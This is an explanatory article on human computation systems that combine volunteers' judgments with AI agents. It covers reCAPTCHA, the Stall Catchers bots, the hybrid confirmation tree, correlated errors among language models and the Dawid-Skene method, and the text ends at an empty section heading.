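# What Human Computation Projects Show About Systems That Mix People and AI Agents

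## Human computation and the places AI takes in it

Human computation is the practice of organising people's judgments as steps in a larger computation, usually with software that hands out the work and combines the answers. Volunteers on the website Galaxy Zoo classify photographs of galaxies, crowds of forecasters estimate the probabilities of future events, and users of the social network X write and rate corrections to misleading posts through a programme called Community Notes. Each of these systems produces its results by applying a rule to many people's answers.

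Many human computation systems now also include AI agents, from text-recognition programs to large language models. This makes the systems useful for studying how people and machines behave when they work on the same problem. Project organizers often know the correct answers for some of the items, so they can count the errors made by the volunteers, by the machine, and by the two together.

### Three overlapping terms

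The modern sense of "human computation" comes from Luis von Ahn's 2005 doctoral thesis, which defined it as the use of human processing power to solve problems that computers cannot yet solve. In *Human Computation* (2011), Quinn and Bederson reduced the definitions then in use to two conditions: the problem is one that a computer might someday solve, and the system directs what the participants do. They exclude Wikipedia under the second condition because its contributors choose which articles to write. They also exclude PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them, because people made those links for their own reasons, possibly before the algorithm existed.

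Some researchers define human computation more broadly. Pietro Michelucci and Janis Dickinson, in a 2016 *Science* article that The Living Library excerpts, call Wikipedia perhaps the best-known example. The narrower definition is more useful for studying mixed systems, because when software assigns the work, a researcher can change the assignments and measure the results.

Crowdsourcing means taking a job that an employee would traditionally do and offering it to a large, undefined group through an open call. Quinn and Bederson distinguish it from human computation by what is replaced: crowdsourcing replaces hired workers with members of the public, while human computation replaces computers with people. The two overlap on jobs that both computers and professionals already do, such as translation. A single translator working behind an automatic translation service would be human computation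 without a crowd. Fortson, Shanley and colleagues note in *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (2026) that, among computer scientists, "crowdsourcing" can also suggest paying many independent people for very small tasks.

The U.S. Code (2016) defines citizen science as open collaboration in which people or organisations take part voluntarily in the scientific process, in ways that include helping to frame the research questions. A project can be all three things at once, like Stall Catchers, where volunteers mark blood vessels in short clips of mouse brains as flowing or stalled. Other projects are only one of the three. *Revisiting Citizen Science Through the Lens of Hybrid Intelligence* (Rafner, Gajdacz and colleagues, 2021) describes the Quake-Catcher Network, whose volunteers plug a motion sensor into a computer and leave the rest to the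 software. This is citizen science but hardly human computation, because it involves so little human judgment.

### reCAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. In the classic version, the visitor types some distorted characters. By 2008 people were solving more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day, at a few seconds each, and their effort served no other purpose. *reCAPTCHA* (2008), by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, described a version that put the effort to use. Archives were scanning old books and newspapers in bulk, but optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts images of text into text, failed on about 20% of the words in older, faded print. reCAPTCHA gave those words to website visitors to type.

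The user had to type two distorted words, shown in random order. The system had the answer to only one of them, the control word. If the user typed the control word correctly, the system let them through and recorded their other answer as a plausible guess at the unknown word. The control word was a gold question, meaning a task with a known answer that tests the contributor.

Two OCR programs first read each scanned page. Software compared their readings with each other and with an English dictionary, and marked a word as suspicious if the programs disagreed on it or the dictionary lacked it. The system then showed each suspicious word to several users, distorted differently each time. A user's answer counted as one vote and each OCR program's guess as half a vote, and a spelling needed at least 2.5 votes to win. Two users could settle a word if they agreed with each other and with one of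 the programs. Three users who agreed with each other could settle it against both programs, and in that case the solved word became a control word for later users. Because the two programs had at most one vote between them, no spelling could win unless at least two people typed it. If six users rejected a word before any spelling had won, the system discarded it as unreadable. About 68% of words needed only two human answers.

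Von Ahn and colleagues tested reCAPTCHA on 24,080 words from 50 *New York Times* articles, published in five different years between 1860 and 1970. It got 99.1% of the words right, compared with 83.5% for a standard OCR program. reCAPTCHA made 216 errors, and the professional transcribers who supplied the answer key made 189, which the researchers then corrected. reCAPTCHA was nearly as accurate as the professionals even though its users saw each word without the surrounding sentence.

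The most common source of the remaining errors was the OCR software, which sometimes split the text in the wrong places and sometimes missed words altogether, so that no user saw them. Other errors got through because both programs made the same mistake and nothing looked suspicious. Von Ahn and colleagues report that 99.74% of the unmarked words were correct. If about three-quarters of the words in the sample went unmarked, which is their estimate for books, that leaves something like 47 errors that no person had a chance to catch and that more voters would not have fixed.

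Computers can now do the reading that reCAPTCHA relied on people to do. *Google's latest Street View algorithm beats its bot-sniffing security system* (Engadget, 2014) reported that an algorithm Google had built to read house numbers could also read reCAPTCHA's distorted text 99% of the time. Google said that it already looked at other clues besides the typed answer. In *HLL* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents solve CAPTCHAs, several models transcribed text perfectly or almost perfectly.

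Bulk transcription has changed in the same way. In *The American Medical Directory Panel*, Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) digitised two old registers of American physicians with nearly 300,000 entries in total. Coding agents helped write a script that processed commercial OCR output and recovered about 97% of the records that human typists had produced by keying everything twice. Combining the script's output with that of a language model that also received the page images raised the figure to about 98%. The OCR and language model cost roughly €0.03 a page in processing charges, excluding engineering and review, while the typists cost €14.70 a page.

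Dahl and colleagues call these figures agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knows how many errors the typists made. The caution is fair, given the 189 errors in the professional transcripts of 2008. People in their project now provide the reference data for measuring the machine's performance, rather than filling in what it could not read, and these data also contain errors.

### The working parts

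For all its simplicity, reCAPTCHA had every part that more elaborate systems need.

| Part | What it does | In reCAPTCHA |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sets the unit of work | Type the two words on the screen |
| Contributor | Supplies an answer, forecast, text or rating | Each user and each OCR program |
| Aggregation | Turns many contributions into one result | A weighted vote |
| Reliability estimate | Sets how far to trust a contributor | Pass or fail on the control word, then a fixed weight |
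| Routing | Chooses which items go to which contributors | Suspicious words go to users, disputed words to more users |
| Release decision | Settles when a result may leave the system | Accept at 2.5 votes, discard after six rejections |

The reliability estimate was the crudest of these. Anyone who typed the control word correctly got one full vote, however careless they were with the rest. Von Ahn and colleagues found that the exact weights hardly mattered as long as a person's vote counted for more than a program's. This is to be expected when nearly everybody can do the task (users passed 96.1% of the challenges), but it can't be assumed to hold for tasks on which contributors differ a lot in skill.

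### Four places for an AI agent

An AI agent can be a voter, a sorter, an adviser or a writer, and its mistakes do different damage in each place.

An AI voter submits an answer that the aggregation rule counts alongside people's answers, as the OCR programs did with their half votes. If the AI's answer is wrong, people can outvote it, and anyone can see the disagreement.

A sorter decides which items people see. Galaxy Zoo, for instance, has used a neural network to send volunteers only the galaxies that are hard for the network to classify. When a sorter wrongly marks an item as easy, nobody looks at it, and the mistake may never be found.

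An AI adviser gives an answer that people see before they give their own. For example, iNaturalist, a network where people post photographs of wild plants and animals, has a model that suggests the species. One bad suggestion can lead many people to the same wrong answer. Their errors are then correlated, meaning they fall on the same items, so adding contributors cancels fewer of them.

When AI acts as a writer, it produces the output and people judge it. An early example was FACTory, a game in which players confirmed or corrected common-sense facts that the AI system Cyc had inferred from text. Today, AI agents draft Community Notes for people to rate. This arrangement works only if the judges can tell a good output from a bad one that reads well.

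The same program can take two places in a system. In reCAPTCHA, the OCR programs first sorted the words and then voted only on those they had flagged. About 96% of the flagged words had been misread by at least one of the programs, which helps to explain why the programs' votes were given low weight.

Rafner and colleagues divide the field more coarsely, into AI that assists with the task and AI that selects the task. They reserve the term "hybrid intelligence" for systems in which people and AI work on the same task, do better together than either would alone, and both learn over time. AI that only selects tasks does not qualify, because it isn't working on the same task as the people. As they acknowledge, though, this depends on whose task one means. A volunteer's task is to classify one image, but the researcher's is to classify the whole set, and choosing which images volunteers see is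 part of that. The researcher's view is better for counting errors, because a misclassified galaxy makes the catalogue less accurate whether or not a volunteer saw it.

### Oversight nodes

An oversight node is a point in a system where a person's approval, rating or veto decides what happens to a machine's output. The more familiar phrase is "human in the loop", which Fortson and colleagues define as the need for one or more people to validate or correct what an algorithm produces. The phrase is a poor guide to how much protection the person provides, because that depends on what the person can do at the node. People tend to confuse three possibilities.

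One option is for a person to correct the answer. A FACTory player who saw a false statement could correct it. This fixes that statement, but the player has to know the right answer.

People can also veto the output, which asks less of them but also achieves less. In NASA's Eclipsing Binary Patrol, machine learning picks out stars that may actually be pairs, and volunteers check the candidates. Volunteers can remove false candidates from the list, but vetoing doesn't recover real pairs that the software missed.

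Last, people can supply a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a language model's answers, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. This can improve many later answers, but it doesn't change the one the person judged, so if that answer has already gone to a user, the rating comes too late to correct it.

A single click can do more than one of these jobs, for instance when a project team uses volunteers' corrections as training data. But a system that collects millions of ratings for training may still have nobody who can stop a bad output when it appears. reCAPTCHA had no oversight node. Its users never saw the OCR programs' output, so they could not approve or reject it, or be misled by its errors.

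### From filling gaps to judging software

Von Ahn defines human computation by problems that computers cannot *yet* solve, so a task leaves the field once software can do it. Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio (2025), in *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?*, looked for signs of this in the 250 papers published between 2013 and 2024 at HCOMP, the field's main conference. They converted each title into a numerical representation of its meaning, averaged these for each year, and measured how far the average moved.

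Since about 2018, well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the field had been drifting from labelling and managing paid workers towards explanation, trust and joint decisions by people and AI. The word pair "task-worker" had disappeared from titles and abstracts by 2021 and "crowd-worker" by 2023, while "human-AI" and "AI-crowd" had appeared. The change was gradual, and Oppenlaender and colleagues conclude that the field has not (yet) gone through a paradigm shift. They suggest, though, that human labour may need to move from generating data to verification and oversight.

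The yearly averages are noisy because each covers only about 21 papers. Titles also show what researchers find worth studying, which differs from what people in working systems spend their time on. Still, the conference has since moved in the same direction. In 2026 it left AAAI, an AI research association, for the ACM, a general computing society. Its call for papers, ACM HCOMP's *1st CFP* (2026), makes human-AI complementarity and alignment the permanent theme. Complementarity means that people and machines together do better than either does alone. The suggested topics range from crowdsourcing to "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

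Citizen science has kept more of the older work. Fortson and colleagues, whose report came out of an April 2025 workshop in Washington, count 1.6 million hours of volunteer effort in 2023 on Zooniverse, the largest platform for this kind of data analysis. They think people are still needed because models go wrong when conditions change. A model trained to find tumours in images from one scanner, for example, can fail on images from a slightly different one. But they describe human attention as scarce and expect that data may soon grow faster than volunteering. They propose having AI agents filter or label the data beforehand, and perhaps route particular items to volunteers who have shown the skill for them.

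The report sets out a research agenda and makes a case for public funding. Its examples describe how projects divide the work, but few include measurements of whether people and machines together outperform the machine alone. Fortson and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of their own remedy. If software sends the work mainly to proven experts, a project may lose some of its other volunteers and their unfamiliar points of view.

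## Combining independent answers to correct errors

Projects have a statistical reason to keep volunteers with unfamiliar points of view. When a system combines answers by vote, a new contributor helps mainly by being right on items that the others get wrong. A second expert who gets the same images wrong as the first adds little, however skilled.

### Why a majority is more accurate than its members

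Suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability h, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability h³. Exactly two are right with probability 3h²(1 − h), because any of the three could be the one who slips. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is

h³ + 3h²(1 − h).

If each person is right with probability h = 0.75, a majority vote of three people is right 84.4% of the time. The improvement comes entirely from people making mistakes on different items, where the other two outvote the one who is wrong. With seven people of the same skill, the majority is right 92.9% of the time.

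Subtracting h from the formula gives the gain over a single person, which simplifies to h(1 − h)(2h − 1). The last factor is positive only if h is above one half, so voting helps only then. At exactly one half, voting gains nothing, and below one half it lowers accuracy. For example, three people who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right 35.2% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet proved more generally in 1785 that if voters are independent and better than chance, a bigger group is more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

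Independence is the harder condition to meet, and people can violate it without talking to each other. For example, if each person gets 90% of easy items right but only 40% of deceptive ones, and 70% of the items are easy and 30% deceptive, average accuracy is still 75%, but a majority of three now reaches only 78.6%. A very large crowd would score 70%, worse than one person, because it would get every easy item right and every deceptive item wrong.

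These are correlated errors, and a standard formula, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies to AI agents, shows how they limit a crowd. Take N voters who are each right with probability p, and let ρ be the average correlation between any two voters' correctness. From item to item, the share of voters who are right has the variance

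p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If ρ is zero, the variance approaches zero as N grows and the majority becomes dependable, but if ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. The same bracket gives the effective number of votes, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.4, seven voters provide about as much information as two independent ones, and a million voters provide as much as two and a half.

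### Stall Catchers and its bots

In 2021 the citizen science project Stall Catchers tried adding machines to a vote of this kind. The project grew out of research at Cornell University on mice with a version of Alzheimer's disease. Blood has stopped flowing in about 2% of these animals' brain capillaries, which cuts the brain's blood flow by about 30%, and restoring the flow restores their memories. To study what causes the stalls, researchers had to inspect so many vessels that answering one research question took the laboratory six to twelve months.

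Volunteers inspect one vessel at a time in an online game. Michelucci, Onac and colleagues (2022) report in *Exploring CrowdBots* that the software needed an average of seven annotations per vessel to reach a reliable answer. The combined answers correctly identified more than 99% of stalled vessels (sensitivity) and more than 95% of flowing vessels (specificity). The crowd could finish a dataset in a month or two.

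The project then used its crowd-labelled clips for a machine learning competition, in which more than 900 participants produced 55 distinct models (the project's other accounts give 70). Lipstein's *Meet the winners of the Clog Loss Challenge for Alzheimer's Research* reports that the best model surpassed 85% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Its sensitivity was still too low for biomedical researchers. In the 2022 entry *Data reuse via imperfect machine learning*, the Human Computation Institute, which runs the game, gives 95% on both measures as an example of what they require.

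The shortfall matters because stalls are rare. Lipstein puts them at about 1% of the clips, or 100 in 10,000. A crowd with 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity would find 99 of those stalls and raise 495 false alarms. A model with 85% sensitivity and 99% specificity would raise only 99 false alarms, but it would miss 15 of the 100 stalled vessels that the researchers were looking for. Lipstein argues that high specificity would let models process large volumes with little risk of losing stalled cases, but that risk depends on sensitivity, since specificity reflects only the rate of false alarms.

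Michelucci and colleagues also noticed that the models varied in sensitivity and in bias towards one answer or the other much as individual volunteers do. No single volunteer's answer goes into the research data on its own either, so the team let a model join the game as one more player and called it a CrowdBot.

The first bot, GAIA, ran the model that had come third in the competition. It marked a vessel as stalled when at least two of the model's three neural networks did. GAIA played in a 24-hour event on 28 April 2021, annotated about two clips a minute throughout, and finished fourth on the individual leaderboard. The ranking is weak evidence of skill, because a bot can play for all 24 hours without sleeping. The researchers then compared the answers of both mixed groups that included the bot and new groups of only people with those from an older study that had used only people. On an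 equivalence test, which checks whether two sets of results are close enough to treat as the same, the mixed groups came closer to the old answers than the new human groups did.

In a longer trial that began on 6 October 2021, GAIA and two new bots, ZFTurbo and Clsc2, worked alongside volunteers through an entire dataset that people alone had analysed before. The new bots ran the other two winning models. The team stopped the bots a little under a month later, when each had analysed every vessel once. As before, the mixed groups reproduced the earlier human-only data at least as well as new groups of people did.

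The bots could therefore join the crowd without visibly changing its answers, but these tests could not show whether they made the answers more accurate. If the old crowd had missed a faint stall, a new group would have scored better by missing it too. The bots had also learned from labels that Stall Catchers volunteers had produced, so some agreement with volunteers was to be expected. A bot that has picked up the volunteers' habitual mistakes will vote with them on the vessels where a dissenting vote is needed. The finding of equivalence also does not show how many human answers each bot can replace before quality suffers.

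Expert labels were also an imperfect standard for judging the groups. In the OECD's *CrowdBots* case study (2022), the project team recalls that the crowd agreed less than hoped with an old dataset labelled by experts. When the team met the experts, the experts conceded that the crowd had been right in almost every disputed case. The crowd also agreed with each expert more than the experts agreed with one another. This makes the crowd a better baseline than it may sound.

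In his talk *AI Readiness Supplement* for the US National Institutes of Health, Michelucci (2022) reported that mixed groups best predicted the expert data. He later told Tran, for the article *Stall Catchers* in *The Scientist*, that people's answers were better than the bots' and the combined answers were better still. That would be complementarity, and the arithmetic of voting makes it plausible. But both reports are one-line statements without error rates, so the size of the gain is unclear.

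### The hybrid confirmation tree

The best example of a mixed vote with published error rates comes from *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). A person and a machine each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the system accepts that answer. If they disagree, a second person gives the final answer.

Let h be each person's accuracy and m the machine's, and assume that all mistakes are independent. The final answer is correct in three cases:

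- The first person and the machine are both right: hm.
- The first person is right, the machine is wrong, and the second person is right: h(1 − m)h.
- The first person is wrong, the machine is right, and the second person is right: (1 − h)mh.

These add up to h² + 2h(1 − h)m. The system always asks one person and asks a second only after a disagreement, so the expected number of human answers is 1 + h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m.

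The natural comparison is a majority of three people that also works in sequence, calling the third person only if the first two disagree. With people who are right 75% of the time, the formulas give these results:

| Method | Correct | Human answers per item |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 75% | 1 |
| Sequential majority of people | 84.4% | 2.375 |
| Machine alone, m = 0.80 | 80% | 0 |
| Tree, m = 0.80 | 86.25% | 1.35 |
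| Machine alone, m = 0.95 | 95% | 0 |
| Tree, m = 0.95 | 91.9% | 1.275 |

With the 80% machine, the tree is more accurate than both the human majority and the machine alone, and it needs 43% fewer human answers than the majority does. With the 95% machine, the tree is still far more accurate than the human majority, but less accurate than the machine alone.

The reason is that the tree departs from the machine's answer in only one situation, when both people vote against it. With the 80% machine, two people correct a machine error on 11.25% of items and wrongly overrule a correct answer on 5%. With the 95% machine there are fewer errors left to correct. The two people now fix 2.8% of items and spoil 5.9%. The balance tips where the machine becomes as reliable as two people who agree with each other, which is at

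m = h²/(h² + (1 − h)²).

For h = 0.75, that limit is 90%. The tree outperforms the human majority whenever m is above h, because it is equivalent to the same vote with the machine replacing one person. It therefore outperforms both the human majority and the machine alone only when the machine's accuracy is between 75% and 90%. If people are right 60% of the time, the range narrows to between 60% and about 69%.

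Berger and colleagues tested the rule on six existing datasets in which people and a machine had judged the same cases and the right answers were known. The people had not used the rule when they made their judgments, so the researchers simulated it. They paired people who had judged the same case, placed the machine's answer between theirs, and worked out what the rule would have decided.

| Task | Cases | People | Machine | Gain over majority of three people |
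|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, images taken with a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 | Neural network | 10.4 points |
| Melanoma, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 | Neural network | 8.5 points |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | Neural network | 7.9 points |
| Rearrest within two years | 1,000 | 400 | Logistic regression | 2.3 points |
| Geopolitical questions, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | Time-series model | 10.4 points |
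| Geopolitical questions, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | Language model | 4.5 points |

The tree was more accurate than the human majority on all six, and it used between 28% and 44% fewer human decisions. It even outperformed majorities of 15 people. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree on all six as well. This held even for rearrest, where the machine was a simple formula based on a defendant's age and number of earlier offences, and was only slightly better than the people. (Forecasters usually give probabilities, which Berger and colleagues turned into yes-or-no answers for this purpose.)

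The value of this result depends on whether the machine could be used alone. Berger and colleagues argue that in medicine and the courts it often can't be, because of public trust, legal accountability, and the risk that a model will fail unexpectedly. European guidelines, for instance, recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Where a rule like that already applies, a tree that is more accurate than a human majority and saves a good share of the work is a clear improvement, though the saving over double reading would be smaller because that starts with only two readers. But the six datasets don't support the idea that adding people makes a good classifier more accurate, so the case for keeping people has to rest on the reasons Berger and colleagues give.

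One of those reasons, that at least one person approves every final decision, is weaker than it looks, although Berger and colleagues stress it. That person usually never sees the machine's answer. They give their own, and the system finds that the two match. If both are wrong, nobody looks again, which happens on 5% of items in the example with the 80% machine. The approval establishes who shares responsibility, but as a check it is no stronger than one person's unaided judgement.

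The tree does offer control over the type of error. Most classifiers produce a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a yes. If the cut-off is so low that the machine marks every mole as melanoma, one dermatologist is enough to diagnose melanoma, and two are needed to rule it out. If the cut-off is so high that the machine never marks one, two dermatologists are needed to diagnose melanoma. Settings in between trade missed cancers against false alarms, and on each of the six datasets at least one setting produced fewer of both than the human majority did. However, the machine alone offered the same range of trade-offs with fewer errors.

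### How correlation changes the result

The table of formula results assumed independent mistakes, which real contributors don't make. Berger and colleagues model dependence as copying. With some probability a second contributor repeats the first person's answer, and otherwise answers independently, at a rate that keeps their overall accuracy fixed. They express the result as Cohen's kappa (κ), a measure of agreement beyond chance that is 0 for independent answers and 1 for identical ones. Putting h = 0.75 and m = 0.80 into their formulas gives the following:

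| κ between people | κ between person and machine | Human majority | Tree | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.4% | 86.25% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 77.3% | 80.6% | 80% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 84.4% | 81.9% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80% |

When people give similar answers, the tie-breaker tends to side with the first person, even when that person is wrong. The tree then loses nearly all its advantage over the machine. But the human majority loses more accuracy because all three of its votes come from people, so the machine's independent vote becomes relatively more valuable.

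When the machine's errors are correlated with the first person's, the share of items that both get wrong rises from 5% to almost 14%, and none of those items reach the tie-breaker. The tree is then less accurate than the human majority, even though the machine is still more accurate than any one person. Disagreements also become rarer, so the average number of human answers drops from 1.35 to about 1.18, which a project that tracked only its workload would mistake for an improvement.

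In five of the six datasets, people's answers correlated more with other people's than with the machine's. The gap in κ ran from 0.09 for deepfakes to 0.70 for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In the sixth dataset, rearrest, people's answers correlated very slightly more with the machine's, and the tree gained least over the human majority. Given the accuracies and correlations in each dataset, the model correctly predicts that the tree does better than the human majority and worse than the machine on all six.

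### Why many copies of one model add little

Machine votes cost much less than human votes, but extra copies of a single model add no information if they always give the same answer. Their correlation is then 1, and the formula for effective votes gives exactly one, however many copies there are. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit for the error rate. As the correlation approaches 1, the error rate of even an infinitely large ensemble approaches that of a single member.

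Language models usually have some randomness in their output, so repeated runs can give different answers, and taking a vote among those answers can help. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Voting works when runs make different mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes. If 60% of runs give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one, adding more runs makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

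Models from different companies can still make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and the reference answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel got 72.0% right, and its best member got 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best member clearly outperformed the panel.

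Agreement within the panel was also a poor sign of correctness. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent voters. Mixing models from different companies didn't help much. Two models from the same company were only slightly more alike than two from different companies, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, and weighting them by accuracy barely helped.

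Better models may not make errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among models that were individually more accurate, and among those with the same developer or underlying architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. On the questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, though some of that will be luck, since the questions were multiple-choice and there were 15 attempts at each.

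That last figure is a ceiling, because no method of choosing among the contributors' answers can get an item right if all of them are wrong. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the correlation between pairs of models, which researchers usually report, does not determine this ceiling. Suppose three models answer four yes-or-no questions and each gets two wrong. If they miss questions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4, respectively, all three miss question 1 and the majority gets the other three right. If they instead miss 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, at least one model is right on each question, but the majority is right only on question 4. Any two models share exactly one mistake in both cases, so the pairwise correlations are identical. An effective number of votes is calculated from pairwise correlations, so it is useful as a warning but cannot predict accuracy.

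Chen measured the ceiling for 67 models on a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because the count is small, the true rate of shared failure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. In a mixed system, a person can raise the ceiling only by solving some of the problems that no machine solves.

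Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared ensembles picked for diversity with others of similar ability. The diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100 questions, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. On that benchmark, the diverse ensembles also gave slightly fewer correct answers and left more questions without a majority. That can be a good tradeoff if someone is available to answer those questions.

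People may be a better source of variety than another model. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators carry 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The method somewhat favors people, both because the reference answer was the majority view of the same pool of 100 answers from which the panels were drawn, and because Kohli simulated each panel by drawing ten labels per item as if annotators were interchangeable. This hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes across items. Real annotators who share a background or instructions could well be more alike than the simulated panels suggest.

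## Estimating which contributors to trust

The voting formulas took each contributor's accuracy as known. A working project has to estimate it, usually without knowing the right answers to most of its items. Organisers can look at how a contributor does on gold questions, or at how often the contributor agrees with others. (Forecasting platforms have it easier, because they can weight people by how their past forecasts turned out.)

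### Gold questions and agreement

A gold question can expose a mistake that everyone makes, because it compares each contributor's answer with the correct one. But it measures skill only on similar questions, and organisers tend to pick clear cases because they can be sure of the answers. A good record on clear cases is a poor guide to how someone will do on hard ones. In Space Warps, a project on the Zooniverse platform, volunteers search telescope images for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies massive enough to bend the light of a galaxy behind them into arcs, rings or multiple images. *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI)* (2020) describes a search that mixed simulated lenses in with the real images. Of the easy simulated lenses, 90% ended up with a probability of being a lens above one half, but only a third of the hard ones made the list of promising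 candidates.

Gold answers can also be wrong or biased. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that language models appeared significantly more accurate when the reference labels came from people who had reviewed a model's suggestions. Gold questions take attention that could go to new items, and contributors who learn to recognise them can cheat.

Agreement between contributors can be measured on every item without known answers. However, a contributor who alone is right scores as low as one who alone is wrong, and contributors who share mistakes score too high. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human annotators and several language models labelled the same 90 items in an astronomy pilot. The two people barely agreed beyond chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.17), while two leading models from different companies reached 0.60. Every pair of models agreed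 more than any person did with any model. Judging the models' reliability by their agreement with each other would have given an estimate about three times as high as comparing them with people.

Some disagreement isn't error. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) criticizes traditional aggregation for treating every disagreement as a mistake, even when groups of people systematically see a question differently. Its method uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noise while keeping the group differences. Community Notes also models such differences by estimating each rater's viewpoint from past ratings.

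### The Dawid-Skene method

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating contributors' error rates from their answers alone, and researchers still use it widely. It describes each contributor by a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each response for each true answer. For yes-or-no questions, the sensitivity and specificity determine the whole table.

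If someone knew the true answers, they could fill in the matrices by counting. If they knew the matrices, they could work out the most probable answers. Dawid and Skene start with neither, so they guess one and alternate:

1. Guess the true answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and fill in each contributor's matrix. Someone who said "yes" to 45 of the 50 items currently labelled "yes" gets a sensitivity of 0.9. Also record what share of all items are labelled "yes".
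3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability that each item is a "yes". Start from the overall share of "yes" items, expressed as odds. Each "yes" response multiplies the odds by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), and each "no" multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity)/specificity.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. An item with a 70% probability of "yes" counts as 0.7 of a "yes" item and 0.3 of a "no" item in the next round.

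Weighting answers by each contributor's accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose the odds of "yes" start even, one careful contributor is right 90% of the time, and two careless ones are right 60% of the time, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". A careless "yes" multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a careful "no" divides them by 9. If the two careless contributors say "yes" and the careful one says "no", the odds are 1.5 × 1.5/9 = 0.25, or a 20% probability of "yes". In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid-Skene recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting did. The advantage fell by about half when the simulation had no adversarial annotators.

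*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out the strong assumptions behind the method. The method assumes that each contributor behaves the same way throughout, that contributors' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, and that the only thing about an item that affects the response is its true answer, so that all lenses, for example, are equally easy to spot.

### How it can settle on a shared mistake

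Suppose two AI models and a person classify 100 images, of which 20 contain bright lenses, 30 contain faint lenses and 50 contain none. Both models get the bright lenses and the empty images right but miss every faint lens. The person is right on 90% of each kind. The models always agree, so they win every majority vote, and the first guess labels all 30 faint lenses "no". The method then fills in the matrices as if those labels were true:

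| | Actual sensitivity | Actual specificity | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Person | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% |

The models look perfect, and the person seems to raise false alarms on 40% of the empty images. Most of these "false alarms" are faint lenses that the person found. When the method recalculates the answers, the two models outweigh the person on every image, so no label changes and the calculation stops. The method gets 70% of the images right, while the person alone would have got 90%.

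Gold questions can fix this if they include faint lenses. If the system uses the actual sensitivities and specificities, two "no" votes from the models and a "yes" from the person give a 76% probability of a lens, and the system gets 92% of the images right. If the gold questions contain only bright lenses, the models look perfect again and accuracy falls back to 70%.

The votes alone can't determine which items are "yes" and which are "no", because swapping the two throughout the estimated truth and adjusting the matrices to match leaves the same votes just as probable. *BayesPath* (2026), which describes an AI system for reading pathology slides, resolves the ambiguity with a separate prior estimate of each slide's answer. Starting from the majority answer also resolves it, but only if the majority is usually right.

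Correlated errors can eliminate Dawid-Skene's advantage over plain majority voting. With Kohli's nine language models, Dawid-Skene labeled 70.7% of the main set of sentence pairs correctly, compared with 72.0% for majority voting. It did slightly better than majority voting on one of the other datasets, with 89.5% compared with 88.7%.

A few known answers can help. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to two language-model classifiers and took the starting values from 400 human-labelled examples. The labels matter a great deal with only two contributors, because a disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. But they set only the starting values, so later rounds can still drift away from the labels.

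### SWAP and the Space Warps search

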